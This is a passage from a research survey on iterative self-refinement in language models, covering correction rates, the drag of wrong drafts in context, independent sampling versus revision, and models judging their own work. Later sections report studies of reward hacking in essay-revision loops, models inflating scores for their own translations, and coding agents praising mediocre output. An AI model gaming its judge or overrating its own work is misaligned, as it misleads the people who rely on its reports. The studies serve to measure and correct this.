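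Yang and colleagues conclude that a perfect check leads to 100% accuracy, and report that their experiments converged there. That is plausible for multiple-choice questions, where a model that gives every option some probability will eventually pick the right one, but it does not follow for a hard proof or program. They also found c and k nearly constant over the rounds for Llama 3 8B. Without a perfect check, a loop keeps changing right answers to easy questions into wrong ones and then fixing them. This steady supply of easy errors may hide the decline in k.

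Experiments on code suggest that the success of repeated repair depends heavily on the problem. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* describes loops of up to ten repair attempts with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first attempt at the same problem had passed. The first repair brought 53% of the total gain. Asking again does little when the model repeats its answer, and in 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, depending on how much history the model saw, it wrote the same wrong program in all ten attempts. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, while errors in logic and algorithms persisted.

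Stronger models may also have harder errors left. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 maths problems each and had them revise only their wrong answers. In one pass, GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku 29.1%, and the more accurate DeepSeek-Chat 16.7%. If all errors had been equally easy to fix, three rounds at these rates would have fixed about 61%, 64% and 42%. A slightly different procedure with up to three rounds fixed 68%, 61% and 20%. DeepSeek's shortfall is consistent with most of its errors being hard to fix, but it made only 30 errors. Li attributes the difference to the kind of error, since calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. The models classified their own errors, so this explanation still needs to be checked by people.

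Measured rates also predict accuracy less well when the mix of problems changes. Reitich generated arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity and had the model Mistral solve them after reading a solution by Llama 3.2. When the mix stayed the same, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 points. When all the problems came from one level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level cut it to 3.8.

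### Can a model correct itself without outside help?

The dispute over this question goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023). In one experiment, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 grade-school maths problems, but only 183 after a round of unaided revision. When it revised only answers already known to be wrong, it reached 195. Reitich infers that the unaided round broke between 8 and 17 right answers, since GPT-4 had only nine wrong ones to fix. To offset even eight broken answers, it would have had to fix eight of those nine. The guided procedure could not break any right answers, so its gain of four means that it fixed four of the nine wrong ones.

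The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no work showing general success at self-correction with feedback from a prompted model. It did find success with reliable outside feedback, with large-scale training, and on some unusually favourable tasks, such as those whose answers divide into parts a model can check separately.

Later results look better. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark built from seven collections of questions, with about 100 questions from each in the main test. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7% on grade-school maths and from 75.1% to 81.8% on competition maths. In a separate test on three harder collections, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote questions to test its own answers, then corrected 40.8% of the wrong ones and made 7.5% of the right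 ones wrong. If those rates held in every round, accuracy would level off at about 84%, so the procedure would help a model that starts at 60% and hurt one that starts at 95%. Results also varied greatly by method. Reflexion, designed for use with outside tools, lowered accuracy on grade-school maths to 67.6% when used without them.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, counted how many answers one revision fixed and how many it broke. The table gives c, k and the limit they imply, calculated from those counts. In a SAT puzzle, the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) tests expert knowledge and reasoning. The BBEH and HLE rows cover only multiple-choice questions.

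| Task and model | First answer | After one revision | c | k | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 94% | 50% | 89% |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| BBEH, DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 92% | 11% | 58% |
| BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 97% | 25% | 88% |
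| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 73% | 16% | 37% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on SAT and more than a third of them on BBEH. Solving a SAT puzzle is hard, but anyone can check a proposed solution by putting the values into the formula, so the model can check its own answers almost perfectly. Few HLE questions allow such a reliable check. The limits in the last column are rough guides at best, because they extrapolate from a single round and assume that all questions are equally hard.

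Zhang tested 29 models with downloadable weights and found that one revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on yes/no questions about a passage, but in only 10 of 28 on grade-school maths. In a separate comparison of five instructions on the yes/no questions, average accuracy fell with every one. It fell least with the neutral wording. When the instruction pushed harder for a different answer, models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

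Results are mixed for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Liu and Meng report in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* that repeated revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, left o4-mini unchanged, and lowered it for GPT-5. The models that avoided a loss were those that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. The experiments do not include the leading models of late 2026. Those models start with higher accuracy on most tests, which leaves fewer wrong answers to fix, so they can lose fewer right answers before revision lowers their accuracy.

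### Why the studies disagree

Results disagree partly because experiments differ in who decides when to stop. If the experimenter ends the loop as soon as the answer is right, or sends back only wrong answers, c is 1 by design. GPT-4's rise from 191 to 195 came from such a procedure, as did the correction rates that Li reports. Such procedures measure k, which is useful to know, but a user who doesn't already have the answer can't run the loop that way.

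A weak first prompt can also make revision look powerful. In Zhang's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on grade-school maths, one of the largest gains for any model. The same model scored 81.6% with its first answers when Tie and colleagues tested it on a sample of the same benchmark. Zhang's counts imply c = 0.81 and k = 0.35, which would limit the score to about 65% however many times the model revised. Because that limit is well below 81.6%, the second request was probably making up for a poor first one.

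In CorrectBench, models' first answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, averaged 18.6%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Self-Refine raised that to 40.7%, the largest average gain for any method without extra training, but part of the gain probably came from fixing faulty prompts or answers in an unusable format.

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Mao and colleagues gave a small model, Zephyr-7B, general instructions such as to avoid stereotypes, and repeated them for five or ten rounds. On multiple-choice tasks, the model's performance settled after the first round. On text generation it took longer, up to about six rounds on average. The first instruction accompanied the original question, so the model had no earlier answer to revise in round 1. The gain on multiple-choice tasks therefore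 came from a fuller prompt, and the later rounds added almost nothing.

Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to falling uncertainty. They applied a simple classifier to the model's internal activity and found that repeating the instruction strengthened the representation of the desired quality, such as non-toxic language, until the effect levelled off. Meanwhile, the model's answers varied less. This may explain why a model stops changing its answers, but the explanation applies equally to wrong answers.

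Studies also tend to give the loop more computation than the method they compare it with. Tie and colleagues report that on 150 competition maths problems, plain answers scored 68.5% and averaged 791 tokens, while the method with self-written test questions scored 75.0% and averaged 2,019. A single answer with step-by-step reasoning scored 69.5% using 1,804 tokens, so length alone did not produce that gain. On grade-school maths, however, step-by-step reasoning in one pass averaged 92.0%, slightly above Self-Refine. Stav and colleagues compare revision only with a single first answer, not with a vote among several.

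### Training a model to self-correct

Better prompts can raise c, the share of right answers the model keeps. Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it. This cut the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. But protecting right answers does not fix wrong ones, and they argue that raising k, the share of wrong answers the model corrects, probably takes training.

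The best-known attempt to train models to correct their own answers is SCoRe, from Kumar and colleagues' 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. In SCoRe, the model answers a question and then revises its answer, and it earns more reward when the revision turns a wrong answer into a right one. Training requires known answers, but the finished model revises without them. In 2025, Ma and colleagues presented a method that trains models to both verify and correct their own answers.

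Tie and colleagues tested three other training methods, with uneven results. On grade-school maths, SuperCorrect reached 84.3% and DCoT 41.2%, against a baseline of 56.8%. But the researchers compared four different trained models with the same baseline, so SuperCorrect's 27.5-point lead includes any advantage its underlying model, a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, had from the start. Final accuracy also doesn't show whether training raised k or only improved the first answers.

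The same uncertainty applies to reasoning models. If their training teaches them to fix errors before they answer, it raises the starting accuracy and leaves the loop mostly with errors that are hard to fix. Tie and colleagues found that added correction methods barely changed the results of DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model and whose first answers were already among the best. However, *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over the rounds when a coding loop supplied feedback, while models without reasoning training levelled off early.

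## How do earlier mistakes in the context affect the next attempt?

In the previous section's equation, k, the chance that a round fixes a wrong answer, is constant. But in a loop the model reads its wrong answer before trying again, which can make it less likely to succeed than if it had never seen that answer. This effect is called contextual drag. When it is strong, a user is better off opening a new session and asking the original question again.

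### How much accuracy a wrong draft costs

The term comes from *Contextual Drag*, in which Cheng, Zhu and colleagues at Princeton University tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, two collections of knowledge questions, a test of reasoning about code, and the number puzzle Game of 24. Each model attempted the problems with nothing else in its context, and then with one or two wrong solutions included. When they included wrong solutions, the researchers also told the model to check each one step by step, give a verdict and write a correct solution. To save money, they ran GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the mathematics.

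| Task and model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics), Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| HMMT 2025, Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| GPQA (science), GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 13.2% |
| Game of 24, Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

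Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on mathematics when their context contained wrong drafts, and some lost far more on other tasks. There were a few exceptions. For example, the small Qwen3-8B did slightly better on HMMT 2024 with wrong drafts than without them.

The researchers chose problems of medium difficulty. They took drafts from the three strongest open models on each task and kept only the problems for which those drafts included at least two right and two wrong answers. That left 21 of the 30 HMMT 2025 problems and 132 of the 198 GPQA questions. Another attempt is most useful on such problems, but the average loss over a whole benchmark would be smaller because models seldom write wrong drafts for easy problems.

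The selection also limits what the results show about the strongest models, because Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of these problems unaided. The test therefore can't show how it would handle a wrong draft for a problem it finds hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro also have identical scores in all three conditions on one competition, which may be a copying error.

The instruction to check the draft explains much of GPT-OSS-20B's large drop in accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues removed that instruction but kept the wrong draft, the model's accuracy on HMMT 2025 rose from 20.5% to 42.3%. The draft still lowered accuracy by 16 points, compared with 38 points with the instruction. But the instruction helped Nemotron-32B on GPQA, where removing it lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 39.4%.

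Repeated mistakes do more damage than a single one. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put the same wrong answer into a conversation up to ten times, each time as the model's own earlier reply. On multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of three small open models fell by 10% to 42% after one such reply and by 24% to 62% after five. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse, by an average of 37% on 43 spatial reasoning problems. The setting is artificial, but a bare loop can produce the same kind of history. In the repair experiments described earlier, models often wrote the same wrong program ten times in a row.

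### What carries over from the old attempt

A model that reads a wrong draft might fail because it imitates the draft, or only because the extra text distracts it. To test for imitation, Cheng and colleagues used Game of 24, in which the player combines four whole numbers, using each once, to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the arithmetic operations as branching points. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other.

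In an invented example, a model must make 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, and its first draft is (6 × 4) + (3 − 2) = 25. Its next attempt might be (6 × 4) − (3 − 2) = 23, which is also wrong and only one edit away. A model that hadn't seen the draft might instead find 3 × (6 + 4 − 2) = 24, which is several edits away. Similarity to the draft doesn't by itself make an answer wrong, since (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) is also one edit away and equals 24.

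Across the models, solutions written after reading a wrong draft resembled that draft more than solutions written without it did. The prompt allowed the model to reuse sound ideas, which might have explained the similarity, but the difference remained when the researchers removed that permission. The models therefore carry over part of the draft's structure, even when their solution looks new.

On multiple-choice questions, models often repeat an earlier wrong answer. Nam and colleagues counted how often a model's wrong answers on GPQA matched the wrong option already in the conversation, which the researchers had picked at random. Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers matched it 70% of the time after two earlier mistakes and 99% after ten, compared with about 33% expected by chance among three wrong options.

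Even a correct draft makes later attempts less varied. In 50 attempts at one programming problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 different programs. After five earlier turns containing one correct solution, it wrote the same program all 50 times. This is harmless if the solution is good enough, but it makes the loop unlikely to find a better approach.

### Labelling the draft as wrong

Cheng and colleagues told the model repeatedly, in capital letters, that the draft was wrong, and warned it not to copy the answer. This would have been enough if the only problem were that models fail to notice errors.

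| HMMT 2025 | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% |

Labelling the draft as wrong removed most of the loss in score for Nemotron-32B but little of it for GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B scored lower with the label than without it. MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, was the one clear exception among the tasks, as most models scored higher with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. Ruling out one option may have helped them, but GPQA is also multiple-choice, and no model scored higher there with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft.

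Models also differ in how well they recover when they detect the error themselves. In the runs where GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the HMMT 2025 draft to be wrong, it solved only 33.9% of the problems, compared with 57.2% on the same problems without a draft. Nemotron-7B improved from 63.1% without a draft to 72.1% with one. These figures overstate how well the models recover, because a model is more likely to spot the error in a problem that it understands. A critique-and-revise loop can therefore fail because the critic misses the error, or because the revision follows the draft's reasoning even after the critic has found the error.

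### Cleaning the context

Cheng and colleagues tried two procedures for removing the misleading part of the context. In one, the model rewrites the draft to correct it, then solves the problem with the rewritten draft in its context. In the other, it writes a general strategy before seeing the draft, keeps only the steps of the draft that fit the strategy, and solves the problem using those steps.

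Neither procedure asks for checking at the final step, so the fair comparison for GPT-OSS-20B is with the prompt that doesn't ask for it either. On HMMT 2025, rewriting raised accuracy from 42.3% to 62.2%, slightly above the 58.6% reached without a draft, while filtering raised it only to 45.8%. On GPQA, filtering raised accuracy from 26.7% to 43.7% and rewriting raised it to 33.3%, both below the 47.0% reached without a draft. Overall, filtering was more reliable. Both procedures at least double the computation, so even matching a single fresh attempt is a poor result.

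The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to abandon a draft once it had found an error. Half of the 80,000 training examples showed the model rejecting a wrong draft and then solving the problem without using it, and the other half showed it accepting a correct draft. With a wrong draft in the context, the training raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, another mathematics competition, from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% without a draft. Accuracy on the other three competitions rose by 2 to 7 points.

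When the context contained a correct draft, the training lowered accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 76.8% to 49.1%, below the untrained model's score with no draft. Nam and colleagues trained small models to resist wrong answers in the conversation. This produced large gains on some tests but did not reliably help the models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. A model that ignores a wrong answer still has only the ability it started with, which may not be enough to solve the problem.

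*AhaPro* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a test of newer models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max, on picture puzzles. When the models had reached a wrong interpretation, deleting their earlier reasoning but keeping the picture and the evidence against that interpretation made them 32 and 39 percentage points less likely to stick with it. However, they found the right answer only slightly more often. When the earlier interpretation was right, deleting the reasoning led to additional errors.

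### Mistakes that build up during long work

An agent working for hours usually takes many different steps rather than attempting one problem repeatedly, and an error at one step could make later steps worse. If it doesn't, and each step succeeds with probability p and the model never repairs an error, the chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. This falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

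Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that accuracy per step does not stay constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers scored each turn by whether the total changed by the right amount, so one wrong total didn't automatically make later turns wrong. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

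Longer contexts alone can reduce accuracy, so the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Greater size largely solved the problem of length, as very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they too got worse as errors were added.

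With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy on this task even when every earlier total was wrong. This seems to conflict with the results on contextual drag, since most of the models in those tests also reason before answering. The difference is probably due to the tasks. In the running total, the models could work out each new step without going back over the earlier answers, and the researchers saw no references to them in the reasoning. In the contextual drag tests, Cheng and colleagues made models study a complete wrong solution to the same problem they had to solve, which is closer to what happens in a refinement loop.

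Keeping only the last few turns in the context also helped models without reasoning, but only because the task depends solely on the latest total. Asking the models to recheck their totals gave mixed results and used up the context faster. It is uncertain how often the effect spoils real work. Sinha and colleagues estimated from written descriptions of failed runs that something similar occurred in roughly 20%, 48% and 33% of failures on three agent benchmarks, but those descriptions can't show that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

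An agent's mistakes also remain in files and databases, which editing the context doesn't change. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had just entered a wrong value in a plan, changed the record of what had happened, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured the share of the next few entries that ended up right. Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content. Rewriting the record as if the agent had entered the correct value, while the plan still contained the wrong one, lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

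The helpful note contained the answer, which a working system often doesn't have. A note that only pointed out the error had no clear effect, much like the labels on wrong drafts. In a second experiment, the researchers varied whether a database change had happened. When it had not, the completion rate was 28% with a false report of success and 45% with an accurate report of failure. An agent that restarts with an empty context therefore needs an accurate account of what is still broken.

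### When to revise, restart or combine

An earlier draft can contain useful work and misleading work at once, and the results for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT 2025 put numbers on the trade-off. It solved 58.6% of the problems without a draft, 76.8% with a correct one and 20.5% with a wrong one. If q is the chance that the draft is right, revising gives an expected accuracy of

76.8q + 20.5(1 − q)

This exceeds 58.6% only when q is above about 0.68. The model's own drafts are right 58.6% of the time on these problems, so one round of revision would lower its accuracy to about 53%. With c = 0.768 and k = 0.205, the formula for the limit gives 47% after many rounds. This is a rough estimate, because other models wrote the drafts and the calculation treats all problems alike, but it explains GPT-OSS-20B's decline under repeated refinement, mentioned earlier. The majority vote kept improving because errors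 in one attempt could not affect the next.

Other comparisons also favour independent attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that Self-Refine and Reflexion perform worse than repeated sampling with the same compute in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that independent attempts also do better on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, especially for Qwen3 and small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. In its sequential runs, simply asking the model to "Please re-answer" worked better than asking it to find problems in its solution and improve it.

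Selective refinement can still match or beat majority voting. The procedure in *CoRefine* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to decide whether to continue, did so with an average of 1.4 to 4.8 attempts per problem, while voting used its full allowance every time.

A third option is to show the model several drafts at once. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, start with 16 independent solutions. For each new solution, the model reads four existing ones, chosen at random, and writes an improved version. Sixteen new versions replace the old set, and the process repeats. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

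| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | SuperGPQA (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Self-refinement, 10 steps | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote, 160 answers | 68.3% | 35.0% | not tested | 48.2% |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

Self-refinement beat the majority vote on HMMT 2025 with about a sixteenth as many answers, so independent sampling isn't always the better choice. Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, even with many samples. Recursive Self-Aggregation was best on three of the four tasks. It generates about as many answers as the vote, but uses more compute because each call also processes four earlier solutions. It raised the score of Google's larger Gemini 3 Flash on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 from 37.8% to 59.3%.

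The largest improvement came from showing the model two drafts instead of one. If independent drafts are each right 30% of the time, at least one is right in 51% of pairs and 76% of sets of four. The drafts also disagree, which is evidence that any of them could be wrong. But the method doesn't remove contextual drag. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, models still performed poorly when most of the drafts were wrong. Repeatedly combining drafts can also eliminate a correct solution that only a minority of them contain. On LiveCodeBench, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the set fell by 6% to 8%.

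Revision therefore makes most sense when the draft is probably sound, or when someone can point to a specific fault in a long piece of work that would take a lot of effort to redo. Restarting is better once a model keeps returning to the same failed approach. The new attempt should then include the facts learned so far, such as error messages and test results, but not the failed reasoning. When it is practical to make several attempts, voting works well for short answers that can match exactly. For programs and essays, it is better to combine the drafts or choose among them.

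Choosing the right answer from several attempts is a separate difficulty. In *AhaPro*, Qwen 3.7 Plus made three independent attempts at each picture puzzle it had previously got wrong. With its old reasoning left out of the context, the model found the right answer to 16 puzzles, twice as many as with the reasoning included, but it selected that answer for only 10 of them.

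## Can a model tell whether its revision is better?

A loop with no outside check relies on the model's judgement to choose between the old version and the new one, and to decide when the work is finished. The basic Self-Refine algorithm skips the choice and always returns the newest version. Adding a judge helps only if the judge can tell better revisions from worse ones.

The equation for repeated revision shows how much depends on this ability. As before, k is the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer and 1 − c is the chance that it breaks a right one. Suppose that when one version is right and the other wrong, the judge picks the right one with probability j. A fix then survives with probability j and a new error with probability 1 − j, so accuracy settles at

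a\* = jk / (jk + (1 − j)(1 − c))

The table uses the earlier example, in which each round fixes 10% of the wrong answers and breaks 5% of the right ones.

| How the loop chooses a version | Limit on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the newer one | 66.7% |
| Judge with j = 0.5 (a coin toss) | 66.7% |
| Judge with j = 0.6 | 75.0% |
| Judge with j = 0.8 | 88.9% |
| Judge with j = 0.95 | 97.4% |

A judge that picks between the old and new versions at random slows the loop down but doesn't change where it ends. If the judge always prefers the latest version, the loop accepts every revision, as it would without a judge.

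### The gap between producing and judging

People often justify self-refinement by saying that it is easier to judge an answer than to produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into something they could measure. A model writes many answers to each question, a judge scores them, and the procedure discards those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is the average quality of the remaining answers minus the average quality of all of them:

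gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes answers and g is the model that judges them. The judge's score for an answer is û_g, and w turns scores into weights, for example 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. J is the average true quality of the answers, so J(f[w(û_g)]) is that average after weighting. When a model judges its own answers, f and g are the same.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, let a be the share that is right, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and e the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The gap is then

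as / (as + (1 − a)e) − a

This is positive whenever s is greater than e. The judge can therefore help even if it makes more mistakes than the writer, as long as it accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. If 60% of the answers are right and the judge accepts 90% of those but only half of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 73%. If it instead accepts 98% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises only to 60.7%.

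Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models, using 128 answers per question. In mathematics, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict, while the smallest models had almost none. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against.

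A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, yet only the largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, gained from filtering. Its accuracy on four-by-four puzzles rose from 9% to 26%. The smaller models apparently could not check the grids reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5's success at revising its answers to SAT puzzles, mentioned earlier, fits this explanation.

Song and colleagues also repeated the process, retraining each model on the answers that passed its own filter. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. As the rounds went on, a small set of samples became more likely to include a correct answer, but a large set became less likely to. This procedure changes the model, so it isn't self-refinement in the sense used here. But in a refinement loop too, selection by the same judge can remove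 rare correct answers that the judge fails to recognise.

### Scores that rise without the quality

A model can score its own work higher after revising it even when the work has not improved. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three open models revise translations, sentences and mathematical solutions for up to ten rounds. They kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. They defined self-bias as the model's average score for its own work minus the true score.

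Each translation lost 1 point per minor error and 5 per major error, down to a minimum score of −25. A graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba into English, before revision and after ten rounds, and found no measurable improvement. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by an average of 8.1 points and its tenth revisions by 14.6. The average overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

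One sentence was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed the disease. Both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this translation −11. Two rounds later, the wording had changed, but the translation still called the mice rats and still got their medical history wrong. The human rater again gave it −11, while GPT-4 gave it 0, the score for a perfect translation.

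In another run, a separate program compared the translation with a correct one and gave GPT-4 the location, type and severity of the errors, but not the corrections. After two rounds the human score was −1, so GPT-4 could repair the sentence when it was given this information.

Some of the inflation would happen even with an unbiased judge. If scores are noisy, a loop that keeps only higher-scoring revisions will collect versions whose scores are high by luck. In a related experiment, models picked the best of several translations. LLaMA2-7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points and its pick from 32 by 20.9. Selection from noisy scores would produce this pattern.

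However, selection does not explain everything. After the models paraphrased another system's translations, they rated them more generously, even though an automatic measure showed that quality had declined. Xu and colleagues conclude that models favour text in their own style. Larger versions of LLaMA2 showed less self-bias over the rounds.

### Essays revised for a model judge

Reward hacking means raising a check's score without doing the work the check was meant to measure. Researchers usually study it in training, where a model's parameters change in response to rewards. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a version of it in a loop that revised an essay but left the model's parameters unchanged.

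One study started with 23 college application essays written before language models were in common use. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay for grammar, depth, detail and style and suggested changes, and another copy revised it. People with a background in the humanities scored the same essays on the same criteria, three people to an essay, without seeing the other versions.

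With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores for grammar kept improving. On the other three qualities, the human scores stopped rising after one round or later declined. GPT-4 also overrated the revised essays, but the human scores recovered in the later rounds, so the two sets of scores did not move in opposite directions.

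The drift depended on how many earlier rounds each copy could see. When author and judge saw the same number, their scores moved away from the human ones, and the gap was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per condition, it may not have disappeared.

Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge misunderstand the criteria in the same way because they are the same model. But they also found that a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, which complicates this explanation. If the cause lay entirely in the model's parameters, the fresh copy should have overrated the essays too. The shared conversation evidently contributed a good deal to the overrating, so clearing the judge's context may be an easy partial remedy.

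The translation and essay experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. They show how a loop can mislead its own judge, but not how often this happens with models from late 2026.

### Agents that praise their own work

Some evidence about newer models comes from engineering practice, which is less controlled. An engineer at Anthropic who built long-running coding loops with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reported in 2026 that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in subjective tasks such as web design, where no test can determine whether the work is good, but poor judgement also affected tasks with verifiable results.

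The engineer gave the judging to a separate agent. He or she prompted it to score each web page on overall design, originality, technical execution and usability, rather than to say whether the page was beautiful, and included examples of scored designs. The evaluator also opened each page in a browser and used it before writing its critique. Over 5 to 15 rounds, the evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off, and the designs usually became more distinctive. However, the engineer often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

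In one run, the agent had produced a polished but predictable museum website by the ninth round. In the tenth, it threw the design away and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. Stopping when progress seemed to level off would have missed the most interesting version, just as it would have missed the late speed-up in Woolf's coding experiment.

Separating the roles was not enough to make the evaluator strict. In early runs, it found genuine faults, dismissed them as minor, and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The engineer repeatedly checked its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the prompt until the evaluator's standards were closer to the engineer's own. Tuning the evaluator this way was easier than making the working agent critical of itself. But it relied on a person's judgement, so the results do not show that a model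 can supply good taste unaided.

The engineer asked a single agent and a larger system, which included the evaluator and a planning agent, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The larger system produced a game that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. Because several things changed at once, the evaluator's contribution can't be isolated, although it did log specific bugs. With the stronger Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks that the model already did reliably, but it remained useful for harder parts of the work.

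### Judging research proposals

Even experts find some work hard to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed them in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Scores from other researchers who had not joined that researcher's discussion agreed with the researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

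The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the pairs, and the worst agreed on about 41%. Chance is 50%, but guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents but scored near chance here, so greater ability on other tasks has evidently not made models reliable at this one.

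Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but more reasoning did not consistently help the other models. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. A loop that always shows the judge the old version first could make the same kind of error.

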